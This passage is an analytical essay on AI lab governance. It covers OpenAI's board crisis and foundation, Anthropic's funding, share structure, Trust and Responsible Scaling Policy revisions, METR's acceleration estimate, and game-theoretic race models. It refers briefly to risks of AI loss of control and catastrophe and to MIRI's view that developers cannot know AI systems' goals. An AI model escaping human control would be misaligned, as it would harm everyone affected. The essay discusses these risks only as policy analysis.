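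Much of the money announced so far has little to do with extinction. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's disease programme, previously oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving. Another $50 million went to 163 community, arts and journalism groups, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the resilience programme, which covers the safety of AI models, biological threats and AI's effects on children. Taylor gave no separate figure for model safety.

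### Control of an organisation whose staff can leave

Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman. But a laboratory is worth little without its researchers and computing power. Microsoft supplied the computing, and California law generally lets employees leave to work for a competitor.

Microsoft's offer also weakened the argument that closing OpenAI could serve its mission. Closing it might have delayed a dangerous technology if everyone had stopped work, but if 700 people had resumed the same work at Microsoft, no charity would have controlled it. The directors could now decide only whether Altman and his staff would build AGI at OpenAI or somewhere else.

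A better-prepared board might still have won. WilmerHale found that the directors hadn't foreseen that the dismissal would destabilise the company, and hadn't let Altman respond to their concerns first (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). Sutskever hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. If the directors had shown senior staff their evidence beforehand, fewer might have signed the letter. The signers also stood to lose a valuable share sale by leaving, so they might not have left if the board had been able to hold out longer.

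The attorneys general had more success in 2025 because OpenAI needed them not to challenge the conversion in court, and its staff couldn't secure that by threatening to resign. This leverage let the attorneys general keep the nonprofit in control. The safety committee lacks such leverage. If it stopped a valuable release, employees could leave for a competitor and investors could withhold their next payment, as they might have in 2023.

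Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy when it funded OpenAI, joined the foundation's board and the safety committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that developers could do a lot on their own, including slowing down. Karnofsky had joined the board in 2017 to argue for safety. Christiano's committee can order OpenAI to hold back a model, but the order would last only if the committee convinced enough of OpenAI's staff that the danger was real.

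## Anthropic: from safety-minded investors to the stock market

Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with five people they had worked with at OpenAI. They thought safety researchers needed to study the most capable models, so they planned to train such models themselves. They didn't want investors to decide how fast they went. Anthropic later became one of the most valuable companies in the world. In the nine months before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, it dropped a promise to stop training if its safety work fell behind, and it announced that AI was about to speed up its research dramatically.

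### From $124 million to $1.5 trillion

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round. Dustin Moskovitz also invested, reportedly on Holden Karnofsky's advice. Tallinn had the impression that the founders didn't want the pursuit of profit to shape their early strategy, and he believes that venture capitalists would have invested if he hadn't. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round, in which his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, bought $500 million of non-voting shares. FTX collapsed seven months later, and technology companies and ordinary investment funds supplied nearly all the money after that.

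| Date | Main investors | Amount | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz | $124 million | Not announced |
| April 2022 | Bankman-Fried (lead), Tallinn | $580 million | Not announced |
| May 2023 | Spark Capital (lead), Google | $450 million | Not announced |
| September 2023 to November 2024 | Amazon | $8 billion | Not announced |
| March 2025 | Lightspeed (lead) | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
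| September 2025 | ICONIQ (lead) | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | GIC and Coatue (leads) | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| Last private round, 2026 | Investment funds and technology companies | $65 billion | Just under $1 trillion |
| November 2026 | Buyers of newly listed shares | $81.3 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The table leaves out some large separate deals. For example, Google invested a further $2 billion from October 2023, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, some of which depends on Anthropic reaching certain milestones. The figures for the last private round come from The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC*. The figures for the listing come from CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*.

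The rounds that Tallinn and Bankman-Fried led brought in $704 million, or 0.5% of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised before the listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But the money arrived when Anthropic had no product or revenue, and it paid for the first version of the company's model, Claude. If Tallinn is right that venture capitalists were ready to step in, Anthropic could have been founded without the safety-minded investors, but they gave the founders about two years in which nobody with much influence over them was pressing for a return.

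Anthropic needs far more money now. The company itself sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, at $83 each, so it received about $79 billion and existing shareholders only $2 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and related buildings and equipment. Its revenue from July to September 2026 was $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, it would take 13 years of revenue to pay for the contracts, which run for up to two decades, so the company has to keep growing whatever its shareholders want.

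In 2026 the Financial Times reported that Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, had also been an early investor in Anthropic. Jones, in *Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind’s CEO and founder*, describes him as an angel investor, someone who puts personal money into a young company, and says he hadn't disclosed the stake. Semafor's *AI industry’s tight-knit leadership class reinforced* adds that Dario Amodei considers Hassabis a role model. Both accounts repeat the newspaper's report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, without independently confirming it. Neither gives the size of the stake. If the report is right, Hassabis stood to gain from the success of a direct competitor, though so did his employer, Google, which owns a large stake in Anthropic.

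### How Anthropic's leaders talk about effective altruism

Anthropic had ties to the movement beyond its early investors. Dario Amodei made an early pledge, through the effective altruist organisation Giving What We Can, to give away a tenth of his income. Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. When Wired asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism that March, she said she was no expert on it and didn't identify with the name, which she thought was "a bit of an outdated term".

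*Anthropic is not being consistently honest about their connection to EA* (2025), an angry post on the movement's main forum, listed these ties and others. The critics have a point about Daniela Amodei's answer, because someone who has spent years among the movement's leading figures knows more about it than most people. But people can share a movement's ideas without wanting to belong to it, and after Bankman-Fried's fraud the movement's name had become a liability for a company that sells to banks and governments.

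KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, on a car journey he took with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students. He recalled that they talked about "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good", which is close to a definition of effective altruism. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares.

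### Who can overrule the shareholders

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since it began. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors have to balance this purpose against the interests of shareholders and other people the company affects, but they don't have to put safety first. OpenAI's directors now do, at least on paper, under terms Delaware's attorney general obtained in 2025.

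The law leaves the balancing to the directors, so it matters who appoints them. Anthropic split that power, and the right to profits, among five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
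| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none of whom has a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic told investors that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can choose directors, who can dismiss the chief executive or refuse to approve a plan. According to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, Anthropic described the Trust publicly in 2023, but directors chosen by the Trust became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when the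 Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

The founders' special share is newer. They had never had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. Together the seven founders own 9% of the company, but the special share gives them a majority of votes. They would keep that majority even if they gave away almost all their other shares, and Anthropic can't weaken it by issuing more stock. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, the special share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The special share disappears once their joint company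 has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

After that, Anthropic plans to divide its board into three groups, each serving three-year terms, so that nobody can replace all the directors at once, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. American companies once used this arrangement to fend off hostile takeovers, and most large ones have abandoned it because it makes directors less answerable to shareholders.

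These arrangements protect Anthropic very well from its investors. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars but have no ordinary voting rights. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board either, but it had leverage because it could offer jobs to OpenAI's staff.

It is less clear that anyone can restrain the founders. Mowshowitz notes that they can overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees agree. A version of this rule existed in 2023, when Anthropic wrote that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic argued that the Trust was an experiment and might need correcting. That is reasonable, but such a rule makes the Trust weakest when it would matter most, in a dispute where the founders and staff are on the same side. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff took the chief executive's side within three days.

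The Trust's membership has changed too. In 2023 its five members included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, and Zach Robinson, who ran part of the effective altruist charity Effective Ventures. At the time of the filing it had four members: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity and used to be a managing director of GiveWell; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants from trustees, but none of the four became known for work on it. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Such trustees may be harder to intimidate than researchers, but they have to rely more on what Anthropic's staff tell them about the danger.

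### What Anthropic promised about the frontier

Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023. That month it published *Core Views on AI Safety*, which said the company generally kept its capabilities work secret "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress" and would be careful about demonstrating what the best models could do. Anthropic wrote that it had started to sell Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

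This described how Anthropic behaved and what it wanted. It wasn't a promise never to release the best model, but some people believed they had heard such a promise in private. After Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, Moskovitz recalled that Dario Amodei had told him Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, said he had come away from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 thinking that Anthropic would build the strongest models it could for safety research, but release only its second-best ones and wait for somebody else to advance the frontier.

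Anthropic never published anything of the kind, so the evidence is what two listeners remember. But their memories agree, and Moskovitz, a shareholder, had no obvious reason to embarrass the company. Most likely, Amodei described a policy he held at the time and the listeners took it for a commitment. The difference mattered a good deal to an investor deciding whether Anthropic would speed up the race.

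Anthropic told other investors something different. In April 2023, a month after *Core Views*, TechCrunch published details of a pitch in which Anthropic sought as much as $5 billion. It planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The pitch didn't strictly contradict what Branwen had understood, because a company could train the best model and sell only the second best, but it is hard to see how Anthropic could have repaid $5 billion that way.

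Within a year Anthropic was releasing models that it described as the best:

- It announced in March 2024 that Claude 3 "sets new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks".
- Three months later it wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence".
- In May 2025 it called Claude Opus 4 "the world's best coding model".
- That November it described Claude Opus 4.5 as the world's best model for coding, for working as an agent and for operating a computer.

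Users largely agreed with Anthropic's praise of its models. Jones reports that by 2026 the company made many of the highest-ranked models on Arena, a site where people compare answers from rival systems.

Anthropic's defence is that it has to be at the frontier to study dangerous systems, influence other companies and be taken seriously by governments. Amodei also told Dwarkesh Patel in August 2023 that Anthropic hadn't caused the burst of competition that followed ChatGPT. He was right, but Anthropic has added to the competition since. Critics reply that each new Claude gives OpenAI and Google a reason to hurry, an effect Anthropic had said it wanted to avoid.

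In April 2026 the company held back again, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that these organisations needed time to repair the weaknesses it found. The company has since released later versions of Mythos.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic did put one promise in writing, in the Responsible Scaling Policy it published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels biologists use for handling dangerous germs. The models of the time were at level 2. A model that made it much easier to cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, would be at level 3, and Anthropic would need stronger protection against theft and misuse before going further. Anthropic wrote that the system would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful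 models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, defended such policies that autumn in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that a company is more likely to stop when it has named the conditions in advance, and that a company that has stopped knows what it must do to start again. His argument depended on the company keeping the conditions fixed when they became inconvenient. Anthropic changed them several times:

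| Version | What changed | Anthropic's explanation | Critics' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced some fixed tests with broader judgments about a model's abilities | A year's experience had shown the need for a "more flexible and nuanced approach" | SaferAI, which rates companies' policies, called it a step backwards, because outsiders could no longer tell when a limit had been passed |
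| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to systems that handle the model | The change was minor | Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted this, since many employees might have such access |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No longer promised to stop training alone if safeguards fell behind | A pause by one company would not help if others carried on | The policy had lost the part that could cost Anthropic something |

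In 2023 Anthropic also promised to define level 4 before it trained a level 3 model, so that it would not be writing the next set of rules under pressure. Later versions of the policy left this promise out. In May 2025, about a week after it narrowed the security rule, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. By then it had named some abilities that would call for level 4, but it hadn't set out the full protections.

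The 2026 change was by far the biggest. Kaplan told Time magazine that it made no sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic admitted that part of its plan had failed. It had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules. Some companies did publish similar policies, but governments had not made them compulsory. Anthropic had also come to think that no company could meet the security standards for the highest levels without a government's help. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In place of the old promise, it publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals with dates.

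Karnofsky, who had pressed for the revision as an Anthropic employee, defended it at length. He thought rigid commitments written years in advance had led the company to put effort into satisfying the text instead of reducing risk. This was consistent with his 2012 argument against complex plans that nobody could correct along the way.

The explanation is honest and may be right. If Anthropic stopped and three competitors didn't, a less careful company would probably reach AGI first. But it was already clear in 2023 that competitors might not stop. A promise to pause matters only if the company keeps it when pausing would set the company back, and Anthropic withdrew this one without ever having publicly paused under it. Chris Painter of METR, an independent group that tests AI models, saw the change as a sign that society wasn't prepared for catastrophic risks from AI.

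Anthropic kept one conditional commitment. Time reported that the company would delay development if it considered itself the leader in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic itself decides whether both conditions hold. If the three leading companies were roughly level, each could truthfully say that it wasn't ahead, and none would have to slow down.

The policy has changed four more times since, most recently in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic (2026) calls it a "voluntary framework".

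### Twice as fast

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". At the time, METR's researchers were inside Anthropic, measuring that pace. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that they studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

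METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a checkable result, so the estimate may not hold for work that needs more judgment. Outsiders can't examine the estimate closely because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that the details could help other developers speed up.

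To see why a doubling matters, suppose that safety researchers need two years to learn how to control a certain kind of system, and that at the old pace the system would have arrived in three, leaving them a year to spare. At twice the pace it arrives after 18 months, six months before they are ready. AI may speed up their work too, which would shrink the gap. If it speeds up safety research as much as everything else, they will be ready six months before the system arrives.

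Anthropic's policy has a threshold for exactly this situation, which it calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The company would meet it if AI doubled the pace at which capabilities improve. What Anthropic told investors changed within eight days:

- On 2 November it warned that it "may imminently meet" the definition.
- On 9 November it wrote in a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't think this model met the threshold, but wasn't certain.
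- On 10 November it told investors that it had now met the threshold, because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading. That seems right, and declaring the threshold met based on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for proof. Meeting the threshold brings extra safety requirements but doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop, because the company had removed that obligation in February. The shares began trading nine days later.

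Mowshowitz draws a harsher conclusion from the original filing. In his reading, Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its competitors if it failed. He also thinks it played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and he notes that it offered to slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic would answer that in September Amodei had asked for a slower pace for everyone.

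*One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a statement by Moskovitz on the day of the listing that Anthropic and its competitors should all slow down. He had backed Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing". Shareholders could not vote down a slowdown, because the founders control most general votes and the Trust controls most of the board. If the founders and the Trust agreed to train the next model six months later, investors could do little except sell. But Anthropic would still have $895 billion of contracts to pay for, and its competitors might not wait.

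## The argument for building AGI in order to make it safe

Anthropic's founders feared what AI might do, and started a company to build it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave their reasons. Holden Karnofsky, by then an employee, defended the strategy in July 2025 in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to effective altruists. That autumn Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained why he was joining the company after nearly seven years of studying AI risk for its main philanthropic funder. Their argument has four premises:

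1. Other companies will build AGI whether or not a careful developer takes part.
2. Researchers need the most capable models to learn how to make such systems safe.
3. A careful developer at the frontier can set standards that rivals copy, and can give governments the evidence they need to write good laws.
4. Its presence doesn't speed up its rivals so much that the extra danger cancels these gains.

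### Will others build AGI anyway?

Karnofsky disagreed with the many people who worry about AGI and think the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would rather go slowly but races because the others do. He told Wiblin that this explains almost nothing, because too many developers don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He thought these developers would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, since they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. He expected progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. He would welcome the slower pace, but thought the harm from losing careful people would outweigh it.

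Carlsmith relies on this premise even more heavily. He doesn't think the benefits of superintelligence justify the present danger of building it, so the only good excuse he can see is that somebody else may build it otherwise.

One objection is that people worried about AGI helped to make the premise true. DeepMind struggled to find investors in 2010, OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build AGI, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Each new company gave the next group a better reason to believe that AGI was coming anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing makes rivals in general more likely to race. Karnofsky could reply that nobody can undo this history, and that Google, OpenAI and several Chinese companies would now carry on without Anthropic. That is probably right, but it is a better defence of staying in the race in 2026 than of entering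 it in 2010 or 2015.

Karnofsky's description of the rivals is also out of date. When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sam Altman backed him, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, and Elon Musk also responded favourably. It is easy to support a slowdown in public before anyone has to slow down, but if all three meant it, the companies are closer to a prisoner's dilemma than Karnofsky thought, and an agreement could help all of them.

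The premise also covers only what happens when one company leaves the race. It doesn't rule out governments stopping every company, and Carlsmith, who wants a worldwide restriction, doesn't claim it does.

### Does safety research need the best models?

Anthropic argued that some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Its examples include Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers using a written set of principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. Researchers need large models to see how such methods behave as models grow, and to prove that large models are dangerous if that turns out to be the case.

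This shows that people worried about safety need access to the best models, but not that they have to build and sell them. METR's researchers studied Anthropic's progress in 2026 without working for the company, and Karnofsky agrees that people outside it do excellent safety research. Anthropic's defenders can answer that outsiders see only what a company lets them see, and can't decide how it trains its next model. A laboratory that wants to make those decisions has to pay for the training. Even if it first wanted the best models for scientific reasons, it then has to sell them to customers to raise the money.

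Anthropic has described optimistic scenarios, in which existing safety methods are nearly good enough; intermediate ones, in which safety takes a great deal of work; and pessimistic ones, in which nobody can control a system much cleverer than people. In a pessimistic scenario, it said, its job would be to sound the alarm and help to stop development. It wrote that it should assume it might be in such a scenario until it had enough evidence to the contrary. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites this passage and argues that Anthropic now behaves like any other laboratory racing to improve its models.

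Anthropic also acknowledged that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. If so, good results with today's best models are weak evidence that it is safe to build the next ones.

### Can one company make the others safer?

Karnofsky described three ways in which a successful company can reduce risk:

- It can find safety measures that are cheap enough for its competitors to adopt.
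- It can gain recruits or customers by being responsible, so that competitors try to look responsible too.
- It can tell the world how its models behave, whatever its competitors do.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the competition to be responsible a "Race to the Top". He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

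Karnofsky compared this with Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. It funded campaigners who asked grocers and fast food companies to buy only cage-free eggs. Many companies agreed because the change was cheap and the protests were embarrassing. He thought perhaps half or more had kept their promises. Laws would have done more for the hens but were much harder to get.

The comparison suggests that competitors may copy a test or a monitoring system but have little reason to copy a measure that would set them back. Companies switched to cage-free eggs because it didn't threaten their business, whereas an AI company that stopped a training run might lose its place in the race. Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause partly because others hadn't made similar commitments compulsory. Karnofsky accepts that the method has this limit. He said he was aiming for a better situation and thought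 that getting to a really low risk would take government policy.

A careful developer might also help with that. Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to audits and admit outside evaluators, and would limit the speed of development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he asked for it to slow. The leader has the most to gain from rules that preserve the current ranking. But rules that also bound Anthropic would still be useful if someone else wrote and enforced them.

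Money is another reason for doubt. In *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*, the writer Andy Matuschak complains that the company never discussed the strong incentives to go faster that its founders, funders and staff would have. Carlsmith decided to take Anthropic shares, at least at first, although he admits they could bias him. Karnofsky is married to one of Anthropic's founders and told Wiblin that nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked.

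### How much extra speed cancels the gain?

Amodei concedes that a company in the lead "accelerates the field". Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but is less sure than he would like to be.

An example with invented numbers shows what the dispute is about. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 20% without the careful developer. If it enters, it has a 30% chance of building AGI first, and its AGI would carry a 10% risk. Then:

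total risk = (0.3 × 10%) + (0.7 × risk if a rival wins)

The total risk stays below 20% only if the risk when a rival wins is below (20% − 3%) ÷ 0.7, or about 24.3%. The careful developer's entry therefore reduces the total risk as long as it raises its rivals' risk by less than about four percentage points. If its good example instead lowered their risk to 18%, the total would fall to 15.6%.

| Careful developer's chance of winning | Risk if it wins | Entry helps only if the risk from a winning rival stays below |
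|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 24.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 21.1% |
| 30% | 18% | 20.9% |

A developer that seldom wins, or is only slightly safer than the rest, can do more harm than good by speeding up the others even slightly. This gives it a reason to try to win, but trying to win is likely to make the others hurry. Its own 10% isn't fixed either, because a company that is racing has less time to be careful.

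The argument also implies that a careful developer should sometimes leave the race. Karnofsky said he would stop if he had a model that could do unlimited harm and saw concrete signs that it wanted to. In a less clear case, he would ask whether stopping would persuade governments and competitors or just make them laugh. Carlsmith can imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out even if no one else does, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

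### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of developers who can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Its assumptions are:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The larger *μ* is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
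- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds AI first. It succeeds with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), an enmity of 0.4 means that a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

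A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win but also more likely to win with a dangerous system. The model looks for the point at which no team would gain by changing its safety level alone. If nobody knows how capable any team is, themselves included, every team chooses:

*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), or complete safety if this comes to more than 1

With *μ* at 2, enmity at 1 and five teams, safety is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

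If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety equals its lead divided by *e*. With a lead of 1 and an enmity of 1, it can afford complete safety. With a lead of only 0.3 it takes a 70% risk, because the second team would overtake it if it took more care. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
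|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. The danger is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When teams know each other's capabilities, those with a close rival give up most of their precautions, and this outweighs the extra care of those with a comfortable lead.

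This counts against starting another AGI company, but not decisively. The teams in the model all want the same things, so the model can't show the benefit of adding one that cares more about safety. The teams also can't copy each other's precautions or lobby for laws. They understand the danger perfectly, whereas Karnofsky's main complaint is that many real developers don't believe in it.

Lower enmity helps in every version of the model. Bova and colleagues use the model to test the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Developers would promise to give away a large part of any enormous profits, so that losing matters less. If the winner gave half its profits to causes that every team valued as highly as its own success, an enmity of 1 would fall to 0.5, and the risk with five ignorant teams would drop from 60% to 20%. In Bova and colleagues' version, the promise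 takes effect only if every competitor signs. OpenAI's limit on investors' profits was somewhat similar, but it covered only OpenAI, which removed it in 2025.

### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds time to the analysis. The model covers the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use to make models more capable. Going slowly gives safety researchers more time to learn, but the laboratory may lose a commercial prize.

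Racing laboratories go too fast for two reasons. A catastrophe would ruin all of them, but each counts only the part of the danger that threatens its own stake. Each also hopes to take the prize from the others, though this gains the industry as a whole nothing. A laboratory will accept another month's delay only if that month reduces the total hazard by at least:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. In Gan's main case, three laboratories require a reduction of 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A common rule serving their joint interest would require only 0.25%.

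| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories race | 28 months | 53% |
| One of three slows to the pace of the common rule | Differs between laboratories | 57% |
| A common rule may add up to 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no such limit | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the unlimited common rule lowers it to about 4%. The ranking of the arrangements is therefore more informative than the size of the gaps between them.

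These results offer support to both sides. One laboratory's restraint achieves only 27% of what the common rule does, which fits Karnofsky's view that a company can't do much by slowing down alone. But its rivals respond by slowing a little, cutting research from 50% to 35% of their computing, whereas Karnofsky expected them to celebrate and carry on. Gan notes that this response depends on the size of the prize, and that with a smaller prize, rivals might speed up after modest restraint.

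Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the common pace if they all published their discoveries at once. This is compatible with the older model, in which the dangerous knowledge is that a rival is close, because that gives a team a reason to hurry. A team that has all of its rival's discoveries can't gain a lead by hurrying. But real companies would publish late or withhold some discoveries, and foreign competitors could read whatever they published.

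Other theorists disagree about whether self-interest can end a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions in which rivals race no matter how terrible the shared disaster would be, because they have so much to lose by coming second. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A report from RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that incentives will favour speed until rivals share an understanding of the danger and build ways to coordinate.

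### The case for stopping

People who want to stop AGI mostly agree that one company can't do it alone, so they want everyone to stop together. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

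In October 2025 the institute organised a second statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that people could do it safely. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed. Carlsmith hadn't signed, because he wanted to think about how much public support to require, but he favours a global ban of the right kind. Some members of Congress have since proposed a legal ban.

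Some people who financed AI companies, including Tallinn and Musk, also backed the institute. Its biggest donation, tokens valued at about $665 million, came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. With that much money, the institute could campaign against AI companies without depending on their shareholders or on Open Philanthropy.

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, once hoped to design a safe AGI itself but now campaigns for an international halt. He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and so can't choose or even know what goals the systems will end up with. They add that engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive the first failure with a superintelligence. MIRI's proposed treaty would therefore cap the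 computing power that anyone could use to train a model, and put large collections of AI chips under international monitoring.

Amodei thinks a pause is neither possible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and believes people can build it safely. Supporters of a treaty reply that it would bind those states too, and that training a frontier model takes so many chips that inspectors could find most violators. Nobody has yet tested whether China or the United States would admit inspectors.

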